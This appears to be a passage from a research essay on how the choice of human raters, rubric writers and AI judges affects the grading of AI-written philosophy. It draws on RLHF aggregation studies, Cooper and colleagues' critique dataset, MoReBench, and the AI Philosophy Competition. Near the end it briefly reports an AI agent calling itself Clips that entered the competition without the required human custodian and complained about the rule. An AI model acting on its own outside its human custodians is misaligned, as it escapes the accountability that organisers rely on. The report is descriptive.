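The two groups' preferences came much closer after Chakrabarty and Dhillon trained the models further on each author's complete works. The writers then preferred the AI's passage in 62% of cases. So how much expert and lay judges disagree depends on what they are reading.

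The first result also doesn't prove that the writers had better judgement. They had the same kind of training as the people whose passages they preferred, so they may have been recognising quality, familiar habits or both. The same uncertainty applies when analytic philosophers prefer analytic essays.

### Votes that hide a minority

Suppose that a fifth of a pool always prefers essays like B, and everyone else always prefers essays like A. If three randomly chosen raters decide each pair by majority vote, essays like B win about 10% of the time. With nine raters they win about 2% of the time, and if the whole pool votes they never win, whereas an average would still record the split.

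Adding raters doesn't help here as it does in the jury theorem, because it only makes it more certain that the majority's training decides the winning label. Organisers might want to know about a specialist who chooses the close reading every time, but the winning labels would look much the same if a fifth of the ratings had been random mistakes.

How developers handle disagreement among raters can noticeably affect the models they train. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate AI answers on gender-related topics. Raters disagreed about most of the answers. The researchers then combined the toxicity ratings in five ways, used them to train models to be less toxic, and had an AI judge score the results.

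| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---:|
| All individual ratings | −0.242 |
| Average for each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's judgement | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Some of these differences probably come from the amount of data, since keeping every rating gives the model more examples and requiring full agreement discards most of them. The comparison between averaging and voting is fairer because both reduce the ratings to one per answer. Averaging still did better, so the disagreement seems to have contained useful information. In this experiment, though, everyone could accept lower toxicity as the goal, whereas raters of philosophy essays may disagree about the goal itself.

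### Screening that removes dissenters

Organisers often test raters before hiring them. OpenAI, for example, looked for contractors who agreed with its researchers at least 75% of the time. A similar test for philosophers, with the same pass mark, might use 20 pairs of essays and an answer key written by analytic philosophers. Suppose eight of the pairs set an explicit argument against a commentary, and the philosophers who wrote the key preferred the argument every time. A scholar of Buddhist philosophy who disagreed with them only on these eight pairs would score 60% and fail, while a careless rater who shared their preferences but made mistakes on four pairs would score 80% and pass.

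The remaining raters will then agree with one another more often. This can look like better reliability, but it may only mean that the people who disagreed are gone.

Removing raters can change the results even if nobody looks at their opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for raters who contradicted themselves among 100 people who had rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI system on a scale from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to essentially the same request in different words.

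Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of the requests. The more consistent half of the raters had given harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so a filter meant only to remove noise made the group stricter.

These raters were inconsistent in their own ratings, which is different from disagreeing with other raters, so the study doesn't show what happens when organisers remove dissenters. Part of the 13-point difference may also arise because someone who rates nearly every request above 90 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open question whether this kind of filtering produces better reward models.

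It is reasonable to ask raters to be self-consistent, but this could be a harsh test for philosophy. In another dataset, one person gave scores of 87 and 54 on different occasions to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the answer could seem either balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater had in mind. A thoughtful philosopher might be similarly inconsistent when rating an essay that ends without a thesis.

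### What the rubric's authors leave out

Good raters can't give marks for what the rubric doesn't reward. Suppose that analytic philosophers write a rubric with five criteria for rigour: a clear thesis, explicit premises, valid steps, replies to objections and good use of counterexamples. They add one criterion for interpretation, and all six carry equal weight. If essay A gets its original marks of 80 on each rigour criterion and 60 on interpretation, and essay B gets its original 60 and 90, essay A wins by 76.7 to 65. These marks came from the raters who knew both traditions, so recruiting better raters wouldn't have helped.

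This can happen even if the rubric writers don't intend it. People can usually divide a skill they teach into more parts than one they rarely practise, and each part tends to get its own line in the rubric. Giving rigour and interpretation half the marks each would correct the totals, but the rubric writers would still decide what counts as interpretation. If they test only whether the essay quotes the text accurately, a dull paraphrase can earn as many marks as a reading that explains why the monk chose a chariot.

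Some vagueness in a rubric can therefore be useful. A broad criterion such as "depth of interpretation" lets a specialist reward something the rubric's writers hadn't thought of, but it also lets other raters grade by habit. A more detailed rubric shifts influence from the raters to the people who wrote it.

### What specialists and other philosophers believe

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey shows how much answers can depend on which philosophers are asked. Bourget and Chalmers compared specialists in a question's area with everyone else. The figures below exclude "other" answers.

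| Question | View | Specialists | Other philosophers |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Is there a God? | Theism | 77.8% (philosophy of religion) | 17.0% |
| Newcomb's problem | Take one box | 22.7% (decision theory) | 46.1% |
| What makes someone the same person over time? | Psychological view | 52.1% (metaphysics) | 62.1% |
| How should we study the history of philosophy? | Rational reconstruction | 57.9% (history of Western philosophy) | 74.1% |

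In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor has placed two boxes in front of you. The open box contains $1,000, and the closed box contains $1 million only if the predictor expected you to take just that box. People who take only the closed box point out that those who do so usually end up rich. People who take both reply that the money is already there or it isn't, so taking the open box as well gets them an extra $1,000 either way.

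Philosophers of religion and other philosophers differ so much over theism that the choice of pool would almost always decide a vote on it. If five philosophers of religion were drawn at random from the table and voted on whether God exists, theists would have a majority about 92% of the time. With five philosophers from outside the field, theists would have a majority about 4% of the time.

So the result depends heavily on the pool, but these figures can't show which pool is right. Specialists have read more of the arguments, which may have brought them closer to the truth. But people who already believe in God may also be more likely to take up the philosophy of religion, or a field's teachers may pass on their own views. Bourget and Chalmers point out that the survey can't separate these explanations.

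Many people would defer to decision theorists about Newcomb's problem but not to philosophers of religion about God, and they may be right. Most decision theorists and most other philosophers take two boxes in Newcomb's problem, though decision theorists do so more often. Most philosophers of religion disagree with most other philosophers about God. Neither survey result shows which group judges the arguments better. The case for deferring to one group has to rest on other grounds, such as the arguments themselves or evidence about why people entered the field.

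The survey also measured beliefs, and a philosopher can give a high mark to an argument for a conclusion they reject, as an atheist might with an excellent defence of theism. The gap in grades would therefore probably be smaller than the 61-point gap in belief. The question about the history of philosophy is closer to grading, because it concerns method. Historians were less likely than other philosophers to favour rational reconstruction, so they might want essay B to say more about the dialogue's original setting, while others might want it to extract an argument and test it.

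### Experiments that change the raters

Ali and colleagues also trained separate models on ratings from different groups, using equal numbers of ratings from each. Models trained on women's ratings were slightly less toxic than those trained on men's, by 0.035 on the measure in the earlier table. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and the difference between models trained on White and Black raters' ratings was 0.046. The pattern held across the seven models tested.

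These effects are modest. The difference between women's and men's ratings was less than half the difference between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote. Ali and colleagues also found no significant spillover. For example, using women's toxicity ratings instead of men's didn't noticeably change a model's emotional awareness.

A second experiment showed a larger difference. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) started with 1,394 raters from the PRISM dataset and used a lottery to choose 145 whose mix of age, sex, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status roughly matched that of American adults. They trained one model on the whole pool's ratings and another on the panel's, for the same number of steps. An AI judge then compared the models' answers against principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed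 and voted on. The panel's model beat the full pool's model 61.8% of the time, although it had about a tenth of the data.

Sana and colleagues also tried keeping everyone and giving more weight to people more likely to be chosen for the panel. That model beat the unweighted one only 52.0% of the time. This is puzzling because they prove that the weighted method's training objective equals the panel method's objective averaged over all the panels the lottery might choose. The gap suggests that some of the panel's success came from the particular people drawn or from details of training, rather than from its demographic mix, but it is hard to know because they trained on only one panel.

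There are other reasons for caution. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were recruited in the US, so the panel resembled Americans less than it appeared to. The judge was also an AI model. Still, the result is decent evidence that applying the same method to a different set of raters from the same dataset can produce a noticeably different model.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used existing ratings to compare experts with crowdworkers, which neither experiment did. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts had judged each pair of AI answers. Jha looked at the 2,885 pairs on which the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts did too. Counting a tie as a verdict, the two groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs, and they chose opposite winners on 9.2%. Both groups still ranked the six models in the same order.

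The ranking stayed the same partly because many of the disagreements cancelled out, and partly through luck. Switching from experts to crowdworkers raised some models' win rates by up to 2.8 percentage points and lowered others by up to 2.1. Four of the five gaps between neighbouring models were under 3 points, small enough that the models could have swapped places. Jha calculates that the two closest models, 0.8 points apart, had a 38% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one of the six models would change position was 28%, and it would be 86% with ten models spread evenly over the same range.

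The cancelling would be weaker if one AI system usually wrote like essay A and another like essay B, because a preference for explicit arguments would then usually favour the same system. Cancelling in the final ranking may also do little to help training, since a reward model learns from the individual comparisons, including those where the two groups chose opposite winners.

The top of a ranking can be more stable than the rest. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) collected judgements of 28 models from 23,404 people in the US and the UK. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 95.6% probability of being the best overall. But a model's position could shift substantially between age groups, which disagreed more than groups defined by any other trait in the study.

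### When the pool should matter little

Several studies find that raters' backgrounds explain very little of their judgements. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed three datasets in which many people judged whether the same texts were offensive. No single trait, such as age or gender, explained more than 6.2% of the variation among people judging the same text. Two people from the same group were at most about 3 percentage points more likely to agree than two people from different groups.

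Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, studied ratings of hateful and offensive language. In the two datasets they analysed in full, none of the raters' traits had a clear effect of its own. Most of the clear effects came from features of the texts, such as the number of hateful words. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) reports a similar result for sexism in tweets, where differences between the tweets accounted for 92% of the variation in labels.

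This is good evidence that not every demographic difference will change the grades. A company with too few raters over 60, for example, may not need to worry much about it when grading philosophy. But small effects can matter when organisers average many scores. Wang and colleagues explain that individual quirks tend to cancel out as the number of raters grows, while a difference shared by a whole group remains.

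If the largest of their figures, 6.2%, applied to two groups of equal size, the groups' averages would differ by about half of the standard deviation within each group. If philosophers' views of essay B's lead over essay A varied with a standard deviation of 10 points, the two groups would differ by about 5 points on average, which is as large as essay B's whole lead in the first example.

An effect may also appear only with certain texts. Maurer and colleagues found that age had no clear effect overall, but hateful words made more difference to older raters' judgements than to younger raters'. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) cites previous studies suggesting that a rater's background matters most when the text concerns it, as when LGBTQ people judge homophobic content. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) reports mostly small demographic effects on labels for social media posts about American elections.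 The largest was on whether a post counted as speculation, which depended partly on the rater's political ideology.

Philosophical training could easily work the same way. A philosopher's tradition might strongly affect how they grade a commentary without affecting how generously they grade in general. None of these studies compared raters from different philosophical traditions, so this is a guess. But training in a tradition seems closer to the writers' training in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment than to age or gender, because it teaches people what to look for.

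The pool should matter least when one essay is clearly worse on every criterion. Suppose the raters who know both traditions give essay C 50 for rigour and 55 for interpretation. The raters who can't judge interpretation would raise the 55 to 70, giving essay C an overall score of 60, but it would still come last with both groups.

The pool should also matter less when the essays are all of one kind. If a company compares ten essays that argue by numbered premises and interpret no text, it matters little that some raters can't judge interpretation. The same is true of criteria that any careful reader can check, such as whether an essay contradicts itself. The choice of raters matters much more in close comparisons between different kinds of philosophy, and a pluralist rubric makes such comparisons more likely.

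## Who has graded AI philosophy so far

Nobody seems to have given the same AI-written essay to raters from several philosophical traditions and compared their grades. But several projects have had to choose people to judge AI's philosophy or set the standard for it, and their choices range from one careful person to a committee of well-known professors. The best documented of these projects is Cooper and colleagues' dataset of rated arguments.

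### One main rater and 951 critiques

The dataset contains 442 positions, which are texts that argue for something, and 951 critiques of them. Most of the positions come from books, magazines, blogs and online forums. The topics include AI safety, decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind and politics. AI models wrote 478 of the critiques, so about half of the raters' work was grading AI philosophy.

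Six people gave 1,458 ratings. Emery Cooper gave 946, rating all but five of the critiques. Caspar Oesterheld gave 211, Alexander Kastner 130, Linh Chi Nguyen 103, Lukas Gloor 43 and Lukas Finnveden 25. The first four of these six are also authors of the paper. The paper calls the ratings expert but doesn't describe the raters' training. This arrangement is close to what Coyne calls the extension role, except that the designers did most of the rating themselves and so had little need to explain their taste to others.

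The rubric has seven scores, each from 0 to 1. "Centrality" is how badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false, and "strength" is how far the critique refutes those claims. Their product measures how far the critique refutes the whole position. A critique that fully refutes a side remark might get 1 for strength and 0.1 for centrality, which gives 0.1. Appeals to authority get no credit for strength, so pointing out that most philosophers reject dualism scores 0 against an argument for dualism. "Correctness" is the share of the critique that is true. "Clarity" is how well a reader who makes an effort can pin down its meaning, so a dense but rigorous proof can get full marks. "Dead weight" measures filler, and "single issue" records whether the critique sticks to one objection. For the overall score, the rater starts from strength times centrality and adjusts for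 insight, clarity, errors and padding.

One position is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three people rated this critique and none gave it more than 0.05 overall, presumably because the premise only reports what somebody believes. Another critique is that the "ought" is in the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The same three people gave that one 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4, an AI model from 2025, gave the first critique 0.9. I expect raters from almost any tradition would side with the human raters once they had seen the reasoning.

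The rubric mainly rewards refutation. To compare two sets of ratings, Cooper and colleagues usually add up the differences between the scores like this:

$$L = 0.5\,\Delta_{\text{overall}} + 0.2\,\Delta_{\text{strength}\times\text{centrality}} + 0.1\,\Delta_{\text{clarity}} + 0.1\,\Delta_{\text{correctness}} + 0.05\,\Delta_{\text{dead weight}} + 0.05\,\Delta_{\text{single issue}}$$

Each $\Delta$ is the absolute gap between two raters' scores, so $L$ is 0 if they agree on everything. Because the overall score starts from strength times centrality, up to 70% of the measure depends on how far a critique refutes its target. That makes sense for critiques, and it would suit essay A fairly well because its premises are numbered. But the rubric has no way to score what essay B does with the chariot dialogue. Cooper and colleagues don't offer the rubric for essays or claim that it covers every tradition,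 so this is a problem only for someone who borrows it for essays.

They used the ratings to rank about forty AI models by how well they judged critiques. A model lost points when it put two critiques of the same position in the opposite order from Cooper, and lost more when her scores for the two were further apart. GPT-5 came first with an average error of 0.080, followed by o3-pro at 0.083 and Claude Opus 4.1 at 0.090, while random answers got 0.173. The margins of error were around 0.017, so the order at the top is uncertain even if Cooper's ratings are perfect. The paper reports no ranking based on anyone else's ratings. But newer and larger models generally did better, as they do on other tests, which would be surprising if her judgements were very eccentric.

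### The agreement test

To measure how far the raters agreed, the team took a random set of 52 critiques of 19 positions. Cooper, Oesterheld, Nguyen and Kastner rated all of them, Gloor rated 43 and Finnveden 23. At first, nobody saw anyone else's scores, and Cooper didn't know which critiques were in the test. The raters then discussed and revised their scores, spending seven to eight hours in two meetings and some more time in written discussion. They were instructed to change a score only for a reason to do with the argument, not just because others disagreed.

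The table uses the measure $L$ to show how far different ratings were from the average of the group's final ratings.

| Ratings of the test critiques | Distance from the group's final average |
|---|---:|
| Each person's first ratings | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Cooper's first ratings | 0.123 |
| Cooper's ratings after she rechecked them alone | 0.077 |
| Each person's final ratings | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

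Cooper moved more than a third closer to the group's eventual view just by rechecking, before she had heard anyone else's view. She could look at AI models' ratings while rechecking, but the team thought these helped much less than the second look did.

Many of the large disagreements arose because raters had read a position or a critique differently, wanted different amounts of detail, or misjudged by eye how much of a critique was true. The vast majority of the large gaps eventually shrank to 0.3 or less. The raters also largely agreed on the strength of one critique while holding opposite views of its conclusion. This is good evidence for the paper's main idea, that people can agree about arguments more easily than about conclusions.

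The final figures slightly overstate how closely the raters agree. Each rater is compared with an average that includes their own scores, and with four raters this makes the gap a quarter smaller than it would be against the average of the other three. After eight hours of discussion, the raters' scores were also no longer independent. Another group might have reached a different consensus, so the first ratings are a better guide to what a new reader would think.

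GPT-5's result depended on which human ratings the team used. The same answers on the same critiques were 0.206 away from Cooper's first ratings but 0.169 away from the group's final average, which made the model look almost a fifth closer to the experts. Some of that drop would come from averaging any set of ratings, because averaging removes slips, and the margins of error are about 0.03.

Three disagreements remained large. In one, the raters kept finding each other's readings of the text implausible.

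Raters also disagreed about a critique of the argument that poverty doesn't limit freedom, because only other people's interference can make someone unfree. The critique compares a person born without legs to one whose government removed their legs just after birth. Its objection is that it is odd to call only the second person unfree. Four raters gave the critique overall scores of 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78, depending largely on how compelling they found the comparison.

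The last example concerned a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. The scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 because the raters disagreed about how far the proposal had already taken this objection into account.

A similar problem arises when a score depends on what everyone is supposed to know already. In one example, the position is that selecting a deaf embryo is morally similar to deafening a newborn, and the critique relies on the view that an act is wrong only if it is worse for some particular person. Many people find that view attractive, but philosophers have developed well-known objections to it. A rater could score the critique on its initial appeal or after considering those objections. Cooper and colleagues tried to balance the two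 but didn't always agree on how. Raters with different training would be familiar with different objections. An attack on the idea of a lasting self might seem elementary to a scholar of Buddhism but new to a metaphysician.

Cooper and colleagues say that other raters might have produced different results. They are discussing intuitions, but the warning probably applies more widely. Four of the six raters co-wrote the paper and had presumably discussed what makes a good critique long before the test, so they may share assumptions that comparing their scores can't reveal.

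### The case for a few careful raters

There is a good case for relying so heavily on one person. Rating a short position and critique took 5 to 15 minutes, so Cooper's share would have taken 80 to 240 hours even if they had all been short. The rubric runs to several pages of definitions and special cases, which few people would learn properly for an afternoon's work. Discussing all 951 critiques as thoroughly as the 52 in the test would have taken each participant about 137 hours of meetings.

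Larger, cheaper pools of raters have tended to produce shallower data. Around 2020, IBM's Project Debater released several sets of arguments that crowdworkers had rated. Cooper and colleagues point out that those arguments were only a sentence or two long and that each rating covered a single dimension.

Using one rater also keeps the scale consistent. If Cooper is harsh, she is harsh on both critiques in a pair, which doesn't change their order. If two people had rated one critique each, the order could have depended on which of them was harsher. It is also clear whose judgement the dataset records, because the published examples give every rater's scores beside their initials. The team kept the original ratings when people changed their minds, so anyone who distrusts Cooper on decision theory can compare her scores with the other raters' where they rated the same critiques.

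On the 209 critiques that Cooper and Oesterheld both rated, his scores differed from her first scores by 0.139, while GPT-5's differed by 0.208. Kastner's and Nguyen's scores were also closer to Cooper's than GPT-5's were. So Cooper's ratings are a decent stand-in for the judgement of the people around her.

A careful rater can't cancel out her own habits, so if she is consistent and undervalues some kind of objection, she will undervalue it all 946 times.

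The team also graded some of its own work. It reports that the long critiques its members wrote are "almost always strong", and one of the positions is a blog post by Oesterheld. Except in some early ratings, the rating screen hid each critique's source, but raters could often tell whether a language model had written it. The scores may be fair, since people who know a debate well write good critiques, but if these raters share a taste, their own writing probably suits it.

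### Philosophers who write the rubric

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, a reply to the moral reasoning benchmark *MoReBench*, reports that professional philosophers wrote the benchmark's rubrics for 1,000 dilemmas, with 10 to 30 criteria for each published case. An AI judge grades the answers, so the philosophers influence the grades only through these criteria. A separate part of the benchmark, MoReBench-Theory, uses 150 examples to test whether a model can reason within five major ethical theories, including act utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, which centres on duty. Its criteria are specific to each theory.

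Even the best models did surprisingly badly on the 1,000 dilemmas. The reply argues that the comparison was unfair because the philosophers had listed everything a good analysis might consider, while the models had written ordinary answers, which have to leave things out. When three leading models wrote rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas, they covered 84–89% of the philosophers' criteria, compared with 68–72% in their ordinary answers.

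That is a fair point about the task, but the new test seems too easy. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model, wrote rubrics that covered 86% of the philosophers' criteria, more than those of the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its ordinary answers covered only 54%, compared with 72% for Gemini's. Since the weaker model beat the stronger one, the new test probably measures the ability to produce a long list of relevant points. The reply accepts that knowing the considerations is different from organising them into a good answer.

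More important for anyone choosing raters, the reply found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's own rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting them to follow the rule raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average, which is as large as the original gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and LLaMA 3.1 8B on the 100 dilemmas. The choice of who words the criteria can therefore affect a score as much as replacing a small model with a leading one.

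The philosophers also seem to have emphasised different things. The reply looked for criteria that appeared only in the philosophers' rubrics or only in those of 11 models. About 36% of the criteria unique to the philosophers concerned consequences, harm or benefit, compared with 15% of those unique to the models. The models had more than twice as many unique criteria, even though the reply used the 100 dilemmas on which the philosophers seemed to have the most unique criteria. Some of the models' extra criteria may be trivial, and another AI model helped decide which ones were unique, but a single philosopher's rubric still doesn't contain everything a reasonable person might look for.

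A high score on *MoReBench* is therefore evidence that an answer covers points a professional philosopher thought important. It is weaker evidence that the reasoning is good, and a low score may partly reflect how the philosopher phrased the points.

### Lawyers who label judges' philosophies

LePhilBench, a benchmark for the philosophy of law, used raters with more uniform training. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three people with legal training, including formal training in jurisprudence, read 220 US Supreme Court opinions. They answered 14 questions about each one, such as whether the opinion follows the text of a law or the purpose behind it. A professor of constitutional law helped design the questions. The researchers then compared AI models' answers to the same questions with the raters' 9,240 labels.

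The raters didn't grade any AI writing. For each question, they chose between two opposed views and "Unknown/Hard to Say", which is simpler than grading an essay. Pairs of raters still gave the same answer only 69% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.474, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement fell to 51% on whether an opinion favoured treating everyone alike or correcting the disadvantages of some groups. If people with similar training differ this much when choosing among three labels, organisers shouldn't expect philosophers to agree closely on a mark out of 100.

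Cooper's team asked its raters to settle their differences, but Zheng and colleagues kept all three sets of labels for the 14 questions. This makes the results messier but shows where trained readers disagree. Leading models agreed with the raters about as often as the raters agreed with one another. The models also chose "Unknown/Hard to Say" more often on questions that divided the raters.

The work took each person more than an hour per case, or over 330 hours in total for 110 cases. Zheng and colleagues warn that the 14 questions come from American legal thought and might need revision for France, Germany or China.

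### Telling Daniel Dennett from a machine

An older experiment used three pools of raters on similar material. Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues trained GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten questions. For each question, raters tried to pick out Dennett's answer from a set of five, where the other four were the model's.

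| Pool | Number of people, approximately | Dennett's answer chosen |
|---|---:|---|
| Experts on Dennett's work | 25 | About half the time |
| Readers of philosophy blogs | 300 | Slightly less than half |
| Crowdworkers | 100 | About a quarter |

Random guessing would be right a fifth of the time. The experts did much better than that but far worse than the researchers had expected, and their knowledge of Dennett gave them almost no advantage over the blog readers. The crowdworkers did only slightly better than chance.

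The experiment is dated, since its model is very weak by today's standards. It also tested whether raters could recognise Dennett's answers, and a rater can fail at that while correctly judging which answer is best. Still, it showed that some background in philosophy could matter a great deal while specialist knowledge added little. We don't know whether the same holds for grading. It probably wouldn't for essay B, where a reader needs to know the text.

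### The AI Philosophy Competition

The first large panel of prominent philosophers to judge AI-written essays is due to report at the end of January 2027. It is judging the AI Philosophy Competition, which Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley organised. Entrants could submit up to three essays on any philosophical topic until 31 October 2026. AI had to generate most of each essay, and a separate report had to explain how. The prizes are $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, with another $5,000 for creative methods.

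The organisers named twelve judges and said more would follow. David Chalmers is best known for work on the mind, John Hawthorne and Cian Dorr for metaphysics, and Matthew Mandelkern, Rachel Sterken and Herman Cappelen for the philosophy of language. Daniel Greco works on knowledge and belief. Branden Fitelson and Kenny Easwaran are formal epistemologists, who study rational belief with logic and probability. Hilary Greaves, Jake Nebel and Christian Tarsney work largely on ethics and decision-making, often with formal methods.

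In Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026), Brian Leiter called the twelve judges good but saw a skew towards fairly technical areas, where language models might be expected to do better. The skew seems real, since none of the twelve is known mainly for the history of philosophy, phenomenology or a non-Western tradition. But it needn't be intentional, because a panel of twelve drawn at random from the PhilPapers respondents would lack a continental philosopher about 44% of the time.

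It would be unfair to criticise the competition for failing to be pluralist, since its stated aim is to gauge AI's philosophical abilities "in a way transparent to the philosophical community" (quoted in Weinberg 2026, *A Request from an AI*). The panel is well suited to judging whether AI can write good analytic philosophy. Fitelson and Easwaran can tell whether an essay on formal epistemology is good, so a win for one would be strong evidence about AI's ability in that field. But it will be hard to conclude anything about AI's ability to write a close reading of a Buddhist text if none wins.

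The panel may also have influenced what people entered. The organisers announced the judges before the deadline, so entrants with several essays had a reason to submit the ones those judges were most likely to favour. A shortage of interpretive essays among the top entries could therefore be due to what people chose to submit.

People also control which essays are submitted. The rules let autonomous AI agents enter, but only with a human "custodian" who gives a real name and email address. Weinberg received a complaint from an AI agent calling itself Clips, which had written an essay of about 2,300 words but had no custodian. Weinberg wondered whether it was a prank. The rule seems reasonable, since somebody has to receive the prize, but it means the winning essays will show what people can get from AI when they guide it and choose the best results, which may be much better than what AI usually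 writes.

### Philosophers who would rather not grade it

Journal referees may already have graded more AI-assisted philosophy than all of these projects combined, often without knowing it. In Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026), Maximilian Noichl of Utrecht University estimates that 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance. The figure depends on the detection software and on how many false positives one accepts. Referees who suspect AI use disagree widely about what to do, which suggests that attitudes to AI could affect who agrees to grade and how they grade.

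Daily Nous's *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* advises referees to pause, because their suspicion may unduly lower their opinion of the paper. Among the philosophers and others who commented, one would reject the paper for being AI-generated and called this the "easiest review ever". Another suggested rejecting it without comments, so that nobody could feed them back into the model.

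Other commenters, including two of the competition's judges, would judge the work on its merits. Easwaran, who edits a journal, thinks a largely AI-written paper could be worthwhile, and Greco is uncomfortable with rejecting an otherwise publishable paper because an AI wrote it. Neither seems to be a lenient grader. Of about a dozen submissions that Easwaran had suspected were AI-written, only one had seemed promising enough to send to a referee, and Greco had yet to see a suspected AI paper that was good.

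A project that invites philosophers to grade AI essays will probably get more people like Easwaran and Greco than like the commenters who would reject such essays on sight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all philosophers object to AI-written philosophy and would give a set of AI essays an average of 55, while the other half would give them 70. The profession's average would be 62.5. If 20% of the objectors and 80% of the others accept the invitation, objectors will make up a fifth of the raters and the average will be 67. The difference matters a lot if the organisers want to say what philosophers think of AI's work or compare it with human work, but hardly at all if they only want to rank the AI essays against one another.

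Objectors' marks may be no less trustworthy than volunteers'. Some people object for reasons unrelated to quality, such as the power of technology companies, environmental damage or the effect on graduate students. They might grade fairly if they agreed to do it, and their knowledge is lost if they don't take part. Volunteers may be hoping for a particular result.

Attitudes could also differ between traditions. One commenter thought that formal papers in philosophical logic would be no worse for having an AI author, but was unsure about phenomenology, which studies experience from the first-person point of view. One comment is weak evidence, but if phenomenologists do refuse to grade more often than logicians, inviting a fair mix of traditions will still produce a pool with too few phenomenologists.

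Institutions can also refuse. Daily Nous reported that the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published an article largely written by an AI and then decided to prohibit AI-authored content.

### Knowing that the author is an AI

Those who do agree to grade may still score an essay differently if they believe an AI wrote it. Some philosophers would defend this. In *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, published in Daily Nous, Schwitzgebel argues that an expert human's authorship is evidence that a view is worth thinking about, even if an AI could have produced the same text. Readers have little time and can't always follow the details outside their own speciality, so it helps to know that an expert chose the words.

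Schwitzgebel's argument seems right about deciding what to read. It is less convincing as a reason to lower a grade, since a rater has already agreed to read the essay, and careful reading should make the author's identity less important. One commenter similarly argued that acceptance by the journal *Ethics* is such strong evidence of a paper's quality that it no longer matters much whether a human wrote it. But the argument is still somewhat convincing when raters judge work outside their own field. A metaphysician who can't check essay B's reading of the dialogue may rely on who wrote it instead.

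Authorship can also change how people read. Another commenter had always assumed that a hard passage by a human would eventually make sense, but wasn't confident that working through a hard passage by Claude would be worth the effort. This would probably hurt essay B more than essay A, because a reader who stops looking for the reasons in essay B's interpretation will find only a summary. A rater who read the essay less generously than they would a colleague's could then sincerely report that it lacked rigour.

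Even if organisers hide who wrote a text, raters will guess. Cooper's team hid the source of the critiques but could often still recognise the AI-written ones. One commenter, who isn't a native English speaker, pointed out that wrong guesses cause problems too, because using AI to correct grammar can make a person's own work look machine-written. If organisers compare AI essays with human ones, raters may therefore be most suspicious of human authors who write in a second language, some of whom work in the traditions that a pluralist rubric is meant to include.

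In 2027 the Marc Sanders Foundation, which awards philosophy prizes, will offer a one-off prize in the philosophy of mind that permits AI assistance but doesn't require it (Weinberg, 2026, *Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027*). Entrants must remove anything that would reveal who they are, whether they used a model, or which one. This should make it harder for judges to mark an essay down for using more AI than its rivals. But the foundation will run its usual prize separately, so the judges of the new one will know that any entry may be partly the work of AI.

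Raters' standards may also shift as they see more of what AI can do. Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, describes a study that followed 16 philosophy scholars for three years while they assessed anonymised answers and discussed AI's place in philosophy. The scholars increasingly recognised AI's formal competence but drew sharper boundaries around what they counted as genuinely philosophical thinking.

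The philosophers may have been protecting their territory, or they may have learned from experience what the earlier answers lacked. It is hard to know from 16 people how common the change is. Either way, the same philosophers could give the same essay a different grade three years later, so an organiser comparing a 2026 model with a 2023 model would need raters to grade both sets of essays afresh.

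## When an AI judge replaces the raters

An AI judge avoids some of these problems. Organisers don't have to recruit it, and they can use it to regrade three years of old essays in an afternoon. Its standard also stays roughly fixed as long as they keep the same model and instructions. But they still have to choose those instructions and find out which qualities in an essay raise its scores.

### Setting up a judge and checking it

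An AI judge is usually an ordinary language model with a prompt. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) includes a typical prompt, which instructs the model to be impartial, consider qualities such as accuracy, depth and creativity, and ignore the response's length. The model then reasons briefly and decides whether the work succeeded. The prompt has space for a list of criteria, and organisers can also add examples of graded work. Without either, the model has to interpret "depth" on its own, and in philosophy that interpretation may determine much of the grade.

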